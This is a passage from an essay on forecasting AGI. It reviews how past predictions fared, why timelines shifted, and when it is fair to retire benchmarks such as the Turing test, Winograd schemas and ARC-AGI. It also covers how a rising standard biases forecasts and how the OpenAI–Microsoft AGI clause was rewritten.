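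*2025 in AI predictions*, a larger collection, also finds that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, including a promise that one agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The collection warns that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI. Predictions of little change also get less press coverage.

Todd judges company leaders more kindly mostly because of a different scoring method. The collection includes someone who gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and it correctly marks this as false. But AI solved one of these problems nine months after the deadline, while the median researcher's forecast was off by 28 years, so the failed prediction was far more useful for planning. Some promises are late by much more than nine months, however. For example, AI is clearly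 not yet smarter than every human at everything.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable parts of their scenario were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell furthest short. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By autumn, Todd put the overall pace at 70–90% and considered *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts anyone had made.

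Older predictions of human-level AI were too early by a much wider margin. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that he was confident computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. The site collects only failures, so it can't show how common they were. Still, many famous forecasts of AGI have failed over the past sixty years, and no forecaster has yet given a date for AGI that proved too late.

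### When AGI dates moved later

AGI forecasts also moved later during 2025. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reports that the Metaculus median for general AI went from July 2031 at the start of that year to November 2033 by the following January. In June 2026, the median was still in 2033. Some of that shift comes from time passing without AGI, but Wiblin also describes a real change of mood and several reasons for it.

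One was that the skill models gained from training on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked, mostly didn't carry over to messier work through 2025. Enthusiasts had expected it to spread to tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event.

Another reason was the computing power that reasoning models need. Wiblin says more than two thirds of their improvement came from letting them think for longer. Going from no thinking time to a minute per question is feasible, but there aren't enough chips in the world to go to 100 minutes for ordinary use. That made the gains look like a one-off. The AI Futures Project also realised that its first model had left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Correcting this pushed its dates back by one to two years.

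These arguments were sensible, but when Wiblin recorded them in January 2026 he admitted he wasn't confident in them, because companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had already been running at nearly twice its old rate since October 2025. People who pushed their dates back during that period seem to have made a mistake, but they were reacting to evidence rather than habitually underestimating progress.

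Forecasts of small economic effects have held up best. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed. So far, AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. A study that AI Forecast Ledger noted in October suggests one reason: coding agents helped companies produce more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it all.

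### Why a predictable error calls for a correction now

If forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress for years, they should correct for that now instead of waiting for each new surprise. A forecaster who can predict how she will revise her estimate is already making a mistake by not revising it.

Suppose she gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. In the coming year she will see either rapid progress, which would raise her estimate to 60%, or slow progress, which would lower it to 10%. If she thinks rapid progress is 40% likely, the average of her possible next estimates is

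0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%,

which is what she believes now. Statisticians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale, and a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities always have it. She will change her mind, but she can't say in which direction.

Now suppose she looks back and notices that progress has been rapid in about seven years out of ten. If she expects that to continue, the average becomes

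0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

She should say 45% today. If she stays at 30% and waits for the evidence, she is ignoring something she already knows.

The rule applies to probabilities, not median dates, which can drift without anyone making a mistake. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already. Her median is always about 2.4 years away, so every year without AGI pushes it back by a year. This drift doesn't show a bias towards early dates, because she was right to allow for the years in which AGI might have come. A median that moves later is therefore weak evidence that forecasters expected AGI too early. A median that moves *earlier* while AGI fails to arrive, as the AI researchers' did between 2016 and 2023, is stronger evidence that their forecasts had been too slow. Even then, one big revision could reflect a single surprise, so it would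 take repeated revisions in the same direction to show a bias.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022, some teams in a forecasting tournament wrote that recent progress had been faster than people predicted, but the superforecasters still gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by mid-2025. After the Forecasting Research Institute published its findings about those misses in September 2025, its LEAP panel made the same kind of error in surveys that autumn and winter. Forecasters predicting AI test results should probably start from the recent trend and assume somewhat faster progress.

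The LEAP panel's broader views have moved in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among experts who answered in both years, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. This single revision doesn't show that the panel will revise upwards again.

The pattern is much less regular for AGI dates. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026, in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" It moved them earlier again in August and November. Three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way, so this is not much of a pattern yet. The November revision was larger than the others, and the group's model had badly underestimated the speed-up that caused it, but one bad miss doesn't show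 that the group's forecasts are predictably wrong.

Adjusting forecasts because earlier ones were too slow also risks correcting the same error twice. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. Moving his current forecasts earlier because his old ones were too slow would adjust for an error he has already removed. The same applies to the Metaculus date, which has moved almost three years earlier since June.

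### From early benchmarks to early AGI

Imagine a forecaster at the start of 2025 who expected AI to master the hardest tests in 2030 and AGI to follow 15 years later, in 2045. AI masters the tests in 2026. Her new date depends on why she was wrong:

| What she concludes | New date for AGI |
|---|---|
| The tests were easier than they looked, and nothing else has changed | 2045 |
| The tests came early, and the last stage will still take 15 years | 2041 |
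| All progress is five times as fast as she thought | 2029 |

The benchmark record doesn't rule out any of these. People who argue that AGI is close because forecasts have been too slow usually assume that the last row is correct.

People with very different dates for AGI can agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, who was arguing publicly that AGI was several decades away. A crucial part of their disagreement is how much benchmark scores reveal about the distance to AGI. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2022 tournament likewise found no relationship between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. So high scores refute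 the reasoning of people who expected AGI late *because* they expected slow benchmark progress, probably including many superforecasters, but not Erdil's reasoning.

RE-Bench shows that AI can score well on a test of research skills and still be far from doing a researcher's job. METR built this set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. A score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. By the end of 2025 the best model had scored 1.13 on five of the seven problems, but no company had replaced its researchers. The problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Forecasters had predicted a score of 1.1, which was almost exactly right, but their accuracy did not settle how close AI is to automating AI research.

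The early results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium problems also all reflect the same acceleration since 2024, so they are closer to one or two surprises than to a dozen. That acceleration happened while companies were rapidly increasing their spending on chips, electricity and staff. Wiblin expects such increases to become much harder between about 2028 and 2032, by which time AI would be using a huge fraction of the world's supply of these, and training a single model might cost $1 trillion or more. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, forecasts based on progress in the mid-2020s could easily turn out too fast.

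The first row of the table, which assumes no change, still isn't very plausible. Many people expected AGI late partly because they thought AI would take decades to produce new mathematics, and that reason no longer holds. The LEAP panel gave its AGI forecasts before the autumn's results, and its members have underestimated the speed of progress in most of their forecasts that can be checked, so 2050 is more likely to be too late than too early. Moving the date several years earlier seems easy to justify, but moving it twenty years earlier also requires believing that AI will become able to do jobs about as quickly as it has improved on tests.

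Revenue is the best evidence for that belief, because customers pay for work they find useful rather than for test scores. It is also one of the measures that forecasters have most consistently underestimated. Epoch AI estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew about 4.8 times during 2025, but many forecasters had expected it to double or triple. Erdil himself said in 2025 that extending revenue growth would imply the full automation of remote work within ten years. He gave that outcome only about a 30% chance, because he expected the growth to slow down.

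## When is it fair to change the test?

AI has passed many hard tests sooner than most forecasters expected, and each time somebody has proposed a harder one. People who expect AGI soon call this moving the goalposts. Sceptics reply that the old test turned out to measure less than people had hoped. Each side is right about some cases, so it helps to look at them one at a time.

### Tests as stand-ins

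Nobody can test general intelligence directly, so researchers test something smaller that they think goes with it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) calls this a proxy problem. A proxy does little harm if it is close to the real target, but the people who propose one rarely give a solid argument that it is.

A test can be a good proxy for general intelligence in people but not in machines. Someone who passes a university biology exam can almost certainly also count the mugs on a table and remember what you told her yesterday. An examiner therefore needs to check only the hard abilities in people, but a machine may have those without the easy ones.

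*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, adds that people can see the full size of some problems only after solving part of them. Self-driving cars did well in a US government contest in 2007. By 2023 they had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but engineers were still meeting situations they hadn't imagined, such as pranksters putting traffic cones on the bonnet or a car driving into wet concrete. On this view, someone who raises the standard for AGI may have learned more about what intelligence involves.

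A critic can object after any result that the test must have been too easy. If she always concludes this, nothing a machine does could change her mind, and her objection is special pleading that gives us no evidence about AI.

*Summits and Goalposts* uses an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to separate fair changes to a test from unfair ones. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers who trusted Newton calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth had also patched their theory, by adding extra circles to the planets' paths, but these only fitted what they had already seen. Lakatos called the first kind of research programme progressive and the second degenerating. A critic who changes the test should likewise be able to make a new, checkable claim about what machines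 can't do.

### Four checks

Four questions help to tell a fair change from special pleading:

1. **Did the critic propose or accept the old test in advance as sufficient?** If she never did, she hasn't moved anything.
2. **What can the systems that passed still not do?** She should be able to name a failure that matters for general intelligence and that other people can observe.
3. **Did she name the new test before the results were known?** If she builds it afterwards from whatever current models get wrong, they are bound to score badly.
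4. **Would she accept a pass on the new test?** If not, the test plays no part in her reasoning, and there is little point in running it.

A critic who fails all four can still be right that AGI is far away, but she can't use the new test as evidence for it.

### Chess, conversation and pronouns

**Chess.** It was fair to drop chess as a test of machine intelligence. Early computer scientists assumed that a chess program would have to master thinking, according to *The AI Progress Paradox*, and Hofstadter was still guessing something similar in 1979. Kocijan and colleagues are therefore too generous to the field when they write that nobody thought chess was essential to an intelligent machine. They reason that most people play it badly and are no less intelligent for that. Those who had expected chess to require thinking had good reason to change their minds in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue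 beat the world champion but could do nothing else. They also didn't need to invent a new standard, since Turing had published a much broader test in 1950.

Turing offered his test as sufficient, at least for intelligence, arguing that if we can't tell a machine from a person, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) uses what most scholars regard as the standard version of the test. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

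Some models received only a brief instruction to pass as human. Others also had to play a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | 23% |
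| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

If interrogators guessed at random, every row would show 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored above 50% in both groups of participants, so people picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. ELIZA's low score shows that not all of them were guessing.

However, the interrogators mostly didn't test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human, so a model that showed everything it knew would have revealed that it was a machine. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems.

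Critics raised this kind of objection long before any program came close to passing. Some argued as early as 1964 that human judges are too easily fooled, and Ned Block argued in 1981 that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. People who agreed with them can dismiss the 2025 result without changing their position. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on the rules for their bet many years before that result, so presumably both would accept the outcome. It is fair to stop treating five minutes of chat as a test for AGI, but anyone who believed in that test until a machine passed it should admit they were wrong about what conversation requires.

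The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought the Turing test was too easy to game, so in 2010 he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge. It uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the machine has to work out what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a simple trick such as always choosing the nearest noun will be right only half the time. People usually score above 90%.

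In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on similar problems. Language models then reached 72.5% on the main set of schemas in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

Levesque and his collaborators had expected a machine to need common sense to do this, but it didn't. Models that chose the right answer often couldn't produce or even recognise the right explanation. Other researchers found that scores fell significantly once they marked answers more strictly and corrected for accidental clues in the sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the challenge's creators, concede that their argument for the test wasn't solid enough.

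They had plenty of warning. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without any understanding. In 2012, seven years before the test was beaten, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier applied the fourth check by asking the organisers whether a pass would convince them that a system was intelligent. In 2013 several researchers suggested making systems explain their answers. Retiring the test was clearly fair, because critics had identified both the weakness and a remedy in advance.

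The next step is harder to defend. Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might use larger tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both every day. A sceptic can still say they aren't reliable enough, which was one of the original complaints. But a sceptic who thought in 2022 that these were the right tests should now think machines have a good deal of common sense.

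### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 and defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since replaced the puzzles twice.

| Version | Released | What the solver has to do | Early AI score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | About 5% | 98.5% |
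| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several rules or steps at once | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions or a stated goal | Under 1% | 100% |

The best scores are on ARC Prize's leaderboard, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 holds or shares first place on all three versions of the test. Contest entries, which must run offline, have also caught up quickly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The first version of the test lasted about five years, the second about one, and the third less than six months.

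ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves an AI needs with a baseline set by about 500 members of the public who played the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people even after learning to win. But in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had made a risky prediction and reported plainly that it was wrong, as a progressive research programme should.

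There was also a dispute about how to run the test. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored below 8% on the leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the official set-up, which didn't let the model keep its earlier reasoning or compress a long history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply, in which he ruled out software built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. Accepting these settings changed the conditions in the model's favour after the results were in, but the rule is sensible and would apply equally to any company.

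ARC Prize now publishes both results. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's settings and 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes. The lower score still matters because ARC Prize believes a real AGI should be able to solve the games in the plainer set-up.

The move from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 passes most of the checks. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so nobody should feel misled about what a high score means. The new games also exposed a real gap. Leading models scored roughly 70% to 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, but a month later frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. This may be partly because companies had trained on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning without being given it. ARC Prize had also announced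 the new version early. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) dates the preview to July 2025, and *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) listed the abilities the new version would test, including exploration, planning and memory.

The earlier change, from ARC-AGI to ARC-AGI-2, looks a little harder to defend, because it came a few months after an OpenAI model had scored about 80% on the original. It was still fair, because models at the time did badly on the new puzzles, which ordinary people could solve.

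ARC Prize would not accept a high score on any version of its test as proof that AGI had arrived. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it calls the remaining gap a moving target by definition. That position is consistent, but the designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A low score on a brand-new version is therefore weak evidence that AGI is distant, and how long the score stays low is much more informative.

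The next revision will be the hardest to justify. ARC Prize would be choosing the new test after AI had beaten the old one. In September it was still exploring what to test, and mentioned open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Most people can't do either, so such a test would also break the rule that made the series persuasive, that ordinary people can pass.

### Research mathematics in 2026

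Hardly anyone had said that proving a great theorem would make a machine an AGI. Aaronson's colleagues had treated it only as a reason to start worrying. So a sceptic who calls this year's proofs "impressive, but not AGI" hasn't changed her test. But if she used to say that language models could never produce new mathematics, she has to take that back.

GPT-5.6 scored under 8% on simple games that people can learn in minutes, but less than two months after that score appeared, GPT-6 Astra had nearly finished them. The low score had briefly seemed to show what these systems still couldn't do. GPT-5.6 had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, so it looked like a machine that had a rare ability but lacked a common one.

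Sceptics now rely mainly on two other demands. One is that AI should do as well in fields where no computer can check the answer. This is a fair test to turn to next, because *ARC-AGI-3* described the limit in the spring, before the most famous proofs, and METR's tests in November still found weaknesses in work that needs judgement.

The other is that AI should manage without a mathematician to guide it, as Marcus argued after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Independence matters, but he probably wouldn't accept an unguided proof as AGI, since he also wants evidence that the ability extends beyond mathematics. If so, the two sides don't disagree mainly about the mathematician's help, and removing it would just lead to another argument.

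### When the goalposts move closer

Sceptics, in turn, accuse enthusiasts of weakening the definition of AGI. They say the term used to mean a machine that understands the world as flexibly as a person does, and that enthusiasts now announce AGI on the strength of scores on defined tasks. Marcus and Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of this in 2023. The history of retired tests gives the charge some support. Levesque's test was meant to detect common sense but measured how well machines could tell what a pronoun refers to, and Turing's question of whether machines could think led to a contest in which a program posed as a teenager.

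Forecasters can reasonably choose a measurable outcome, because other people need to be able to check it and nobody can measure understanding directly. But they shouldn't forget that the score was a stand-in. The same checks therefore apply to enthusiasts. Someone who used to say that AGI would be able to do any job, and who now points to a set of benchmarks, should say whether she has changed her definition or thinks the benchmarks prove she was right.

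A headline score can also obscure how reliable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and used the answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

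| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but almost 30 points behind on consistency. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised should care much more about consistency.

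If Astra's mistakes were random, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. Its score drops much less than that because it gets about 2% of the questions wrong almost every time and the rest right almost every time, which suggests a few specific weaknesses rather than general unreliability.

Nobody knows how people would do by the same measure, so the lower score doesn't prove that these models aren't generally intelligent. Kelly and colleagues had four people try one question from each group, once each and without tools, and they were right 90.8% of the time. If people's mistakes were random, a person would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. People would probably do better than that, since some questions are harder than others. Still, a sceptic who demands 16 out of 16 from a machine may be asking for something most people couldn't do.

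The researchers also chose questions that would trip models up. They kept one only if at least one model on a small panel (five models for the original questions, seven for the variants) failed it at least once in four tries, so the scores make everyday use look less reliable than it is. (Most of the models they went on to test came out later and had no part in that selection.)

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The types of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did poorly at counting objects. This is direct evidence for the argument about proxies, because a test based on what people find difficult will miss much of what a machine can't do.

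Kelly and colleagues expect their standard to rise and eventually to include hard mathematics. This is harmless, because they say so in advance and are describing what users will expect from a product rather than what counts as AGI.

### Writing the standard down first

The obvious way to stop these arguments is to agree on a standard before any machine meets it. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) rates a system's performance and generality separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale's six levels, which run from no AI to superhuman. A "Virtuoso" system performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The scale listed Deep Blue as a Virtuoso Narrow AI and had no example of a Virtuoso AGI.

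This works well for chess, because a machine can get full credit for its skill without anyone calling it general, and nobody has to take the credit back later. But the levels came without a fixed set of tests, so two people could place the same model at different levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, says the field still lacks empirical grounding and proposes a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

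At the start of 2026, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng argued in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI had become a term of hype and that the traditional Turing test couldn't reliably detect it. He proposed a new version called the Turing-AGI Test. The experiment by Jones and Bergen supports his criticism of the old test. Ng was right to propose a replacement publicly before anyone claimed to have passed it, but the new test will settle arguments only if sceptics also agree beforehand to accept the result.

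The most detailed attempt comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, who compare AI with a well-educated adult. Their ten abilities come from a leading theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100% means AGI:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
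| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores date from October 2025, so they leave out every model behind this year's results.

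Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories still earns nine points from the two abilities, and he doubts that a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. The total depends heavily on the formula. Multiplying the ten scores together, as some indexes do so that no strength can make up for a missing ability, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero.

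So a score of 57% doesn't mean "more than halfway to AGI". A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029, but the score for storing memories didn't change between the two models. The weights don't affect what it takes to reach 100%, because a system that gets full marks on everything scores 100% under any weighting. Reynolds's objection therefore matters for judging how far away AGI is, but hardly at all for deciding whether a machine has reached it.

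*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that nobody can narrow the definition's ten abilities after seeing a system's results without openly declaring a revision, so a company can't claim AGI based only on its system's five best. However, Hendrycks and colleagues allow assessors to use the best tests available at the time, and those tests could become harder or easier. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system must act on its own initiative or may wait for prompts.

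Its greatest advantage is that its co-authors include both Marcus and Eric Schmidt, whose forecast about AI mathematicians Marcus had dismissed as fantasy. If a system scores 100%, Marcus can't easily say he never accepted the test.

Even then, people could still disagree about jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation. A system could therefore meet their definition but not LEAP's, which is about professional work.

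## Does a rising standard bias forecasts of AGI?

Raising the standard for AGI can make forecasts harder to interpret, even when critics have good reasons for raising it, because the date AGI arrives depends on the standard in use when somebody makes the judgment. A simple model gives a sense of how much this could matter.

Put AI's ability and the standard for AGI on one scale. AI scores 80, the standard is 100, and AI gains 10 points a year. If the standard stays at 100, AI meets it in two years. If the standard rises by 6 points a year, the gap shrinks by only 4 points a year, so AI needs five years. If it rises by 10, the gap never shrinks and AGI always looks equally far off. In general,

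years to wait = gap ÷ (yearly gain in ability − yearly rise in the standard).

The wait grows quickly as the two rates get closer. If the standard rises by 8 points a year, the wait is ten years, and at 9 points it is twenty. Correcting a forecast for a rising standard therefore requires a fairly precise estimate of how fast the standard rises.

Now take a forecaster in the 6-point case who predicts AI's ability correctly, but assumes each year that the standard won't rise any further:

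| Year | AI's score | Standard | Years left, by her estimate | Arrival date she gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 2.0 | Year 2.0 |
| 1 | 90 | 106 | 1.6 | Year 2.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 112 | 1.2 | Year 3.2 |
| 3 | 110 | 118 | 0.8 | Year 3.8 |
| 4 | 120 | 124 | 0.4 | Year 4.4 |
| 5 | 130 | 130 | 0 | Year 5.0 |

In year 2, AI reaches the original standard, but nobody calls it AGI. All the forecasts the forecaster makes before year 5 put AGI too early, although people who complain about moving goalposts usually say that moving them makes AGI look too distant.

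The complaint is right about a different forecaster, who is asked when AI will reach the original standard of 100 but whose idea of that standard has drifted upwards. In year 1 she thinks the standard is 106, so she forecasts 1.6 years when the right answer is one. A rising standard therefore makes forecasts too late when the question fixes the standard but the forecaster's idea of it drifts, and too early when future judges will apply a higher standard and she doesn't allow for that.

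The extreme case, in which AGI never gets any closer, doesn't fit the researcher surveys. Between 2016 and 2023, AI Impacts' respondents cut their estimated wait for HLMI almost in half. If their standard for HLMI had risen as fast as AI improved, the wait should have stayed about the same. Metaculus's forecast for a "weakly general" system did stay about two years away for a year and a half, but the written tests for that question are fixed, so a date that keeps receding is poor evidence of a rising standard.

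The model leaves out a lot. AI has no single score, since the same system can prove theorems and miscount mugs. The last 20 points may also be much harder to gain than the previous 20. People hold different standards at the same time, and some of them lower theirs. The AI effect also implies that the standard rises because machines succeed, so the two rates aren't independent. If the standard rises 0.6 points for every point AI gains, doubling AI's pace to 20 points a year cuts the wait from 5 years to 2.5. If the standard instead rises by a steady 6 points a year, the same doubling cuts the wait to 1.4 years.

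### Experiments on how people react to AI advances

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for this kind of shift in five studies with 5,111 participants, which they ran before ChatGPT made language models familiar. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the design. The researchers listed 20 human attributes. They thought AI shared ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

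In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Further experiments tested other explanations, including that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

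Participants who had read about AI still considered logic and language just as essential, although Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade these shared attributes. That half of their prediction was the closest to Tesler's remark about intelligence. The experiments suggest that people add new requirements and keep the old ones.

This result is hard to turn into a rate for the model. The researchers' summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, gives the direction of the shift but no effect size. Even if it did, the effect would be in points on a scale of what makes us human, and nobody knows how to convert those into points of AI ability. The experiments also measured ratings after a single article or message, so they can't show whether the shift lasts or builds up with each new advance. Monin thinks the effect is probably growing as AI news accumulates, but he and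 Santoro ask whether people who now use AI tools every day still feel threatened by them.

The added requirements also have little to do with most AGI forecasts. Neither LEAP nor AI Impacts requires a machine to feel love or have a culture. Metaculus's Turing test comes closest, because a machine would have to pass for someone with beliefs and a personality, but the question has included that requirement since it opened.

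*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* comes closer to the discounting that Tesler had in mind. In one of its experiments, a representative sample of 709 Americans each rated two paintings. They judged the first painting less creative, worth less money and quicker to make when it was labelled AI-made than when it was labelled human-made. The second painting was always labelled human-made, and they judged it more creative when the first had an AI label. A label alone can therefore change how much credit people give, but this is a bias in human judgement of art, and it can't affect an exam score or a proof checker.

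None of these participants were expert forecasters, who might be more or less prone to the same bias. Expert forecasters work from written definitions, which should reduce it. But Gonçalves notes that Turing expected experts to explain away a machine's intelligence.

The limited evidence about experts mostly suggests the opposite tendency. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models (2025)*, a survey of researchers, found that those whose goal is to create intelligent systems are more likely to call current systems intelligent. Their goal may make them generous, or people who already see intelligence in machines may choose that goal. *Position (2024)*, a paper criticising unscientific claims about AGI, argues from psychological theory, without measuring AI experts, that experts are under pressure to show they understand AI and that this encourages them to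 see human qualities in it.

A panel such as LEAP could measure the drift directly by asking its members every year how close GPT-4 came to meeting the same written definition of AGI. GPT-4 hasn't changed, so if its ratings fell, the panel's standard must have risen.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Companies can have financial reasons to prefer a high or a low standard. The clearest example is a clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A low standard therefore favoured OpenAI and a high one favoured Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows its wording over the years:

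| Date | How the agreement treated AGI |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft |
| 2023 | AGI meant systems able to earn the maximum profits due to early investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI could declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify it |
| April 2026 | Payments no longer depended on technical progress |

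The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract worth billions. The $100 billion test was easier to check, but it measured profit rather than capability. A system could outperform every human scientist and still fail the test if competition kept its price too low to earn that much.

The panel, which OpenAI (2025) announced as part of a wider restructuring, took the final decision away from OpenAI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the two companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. A strict panel would thus have been worth a great deal to Microsoft, although it could not have extended the research rights past 2030.

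This arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison interprets the phrase about progress to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

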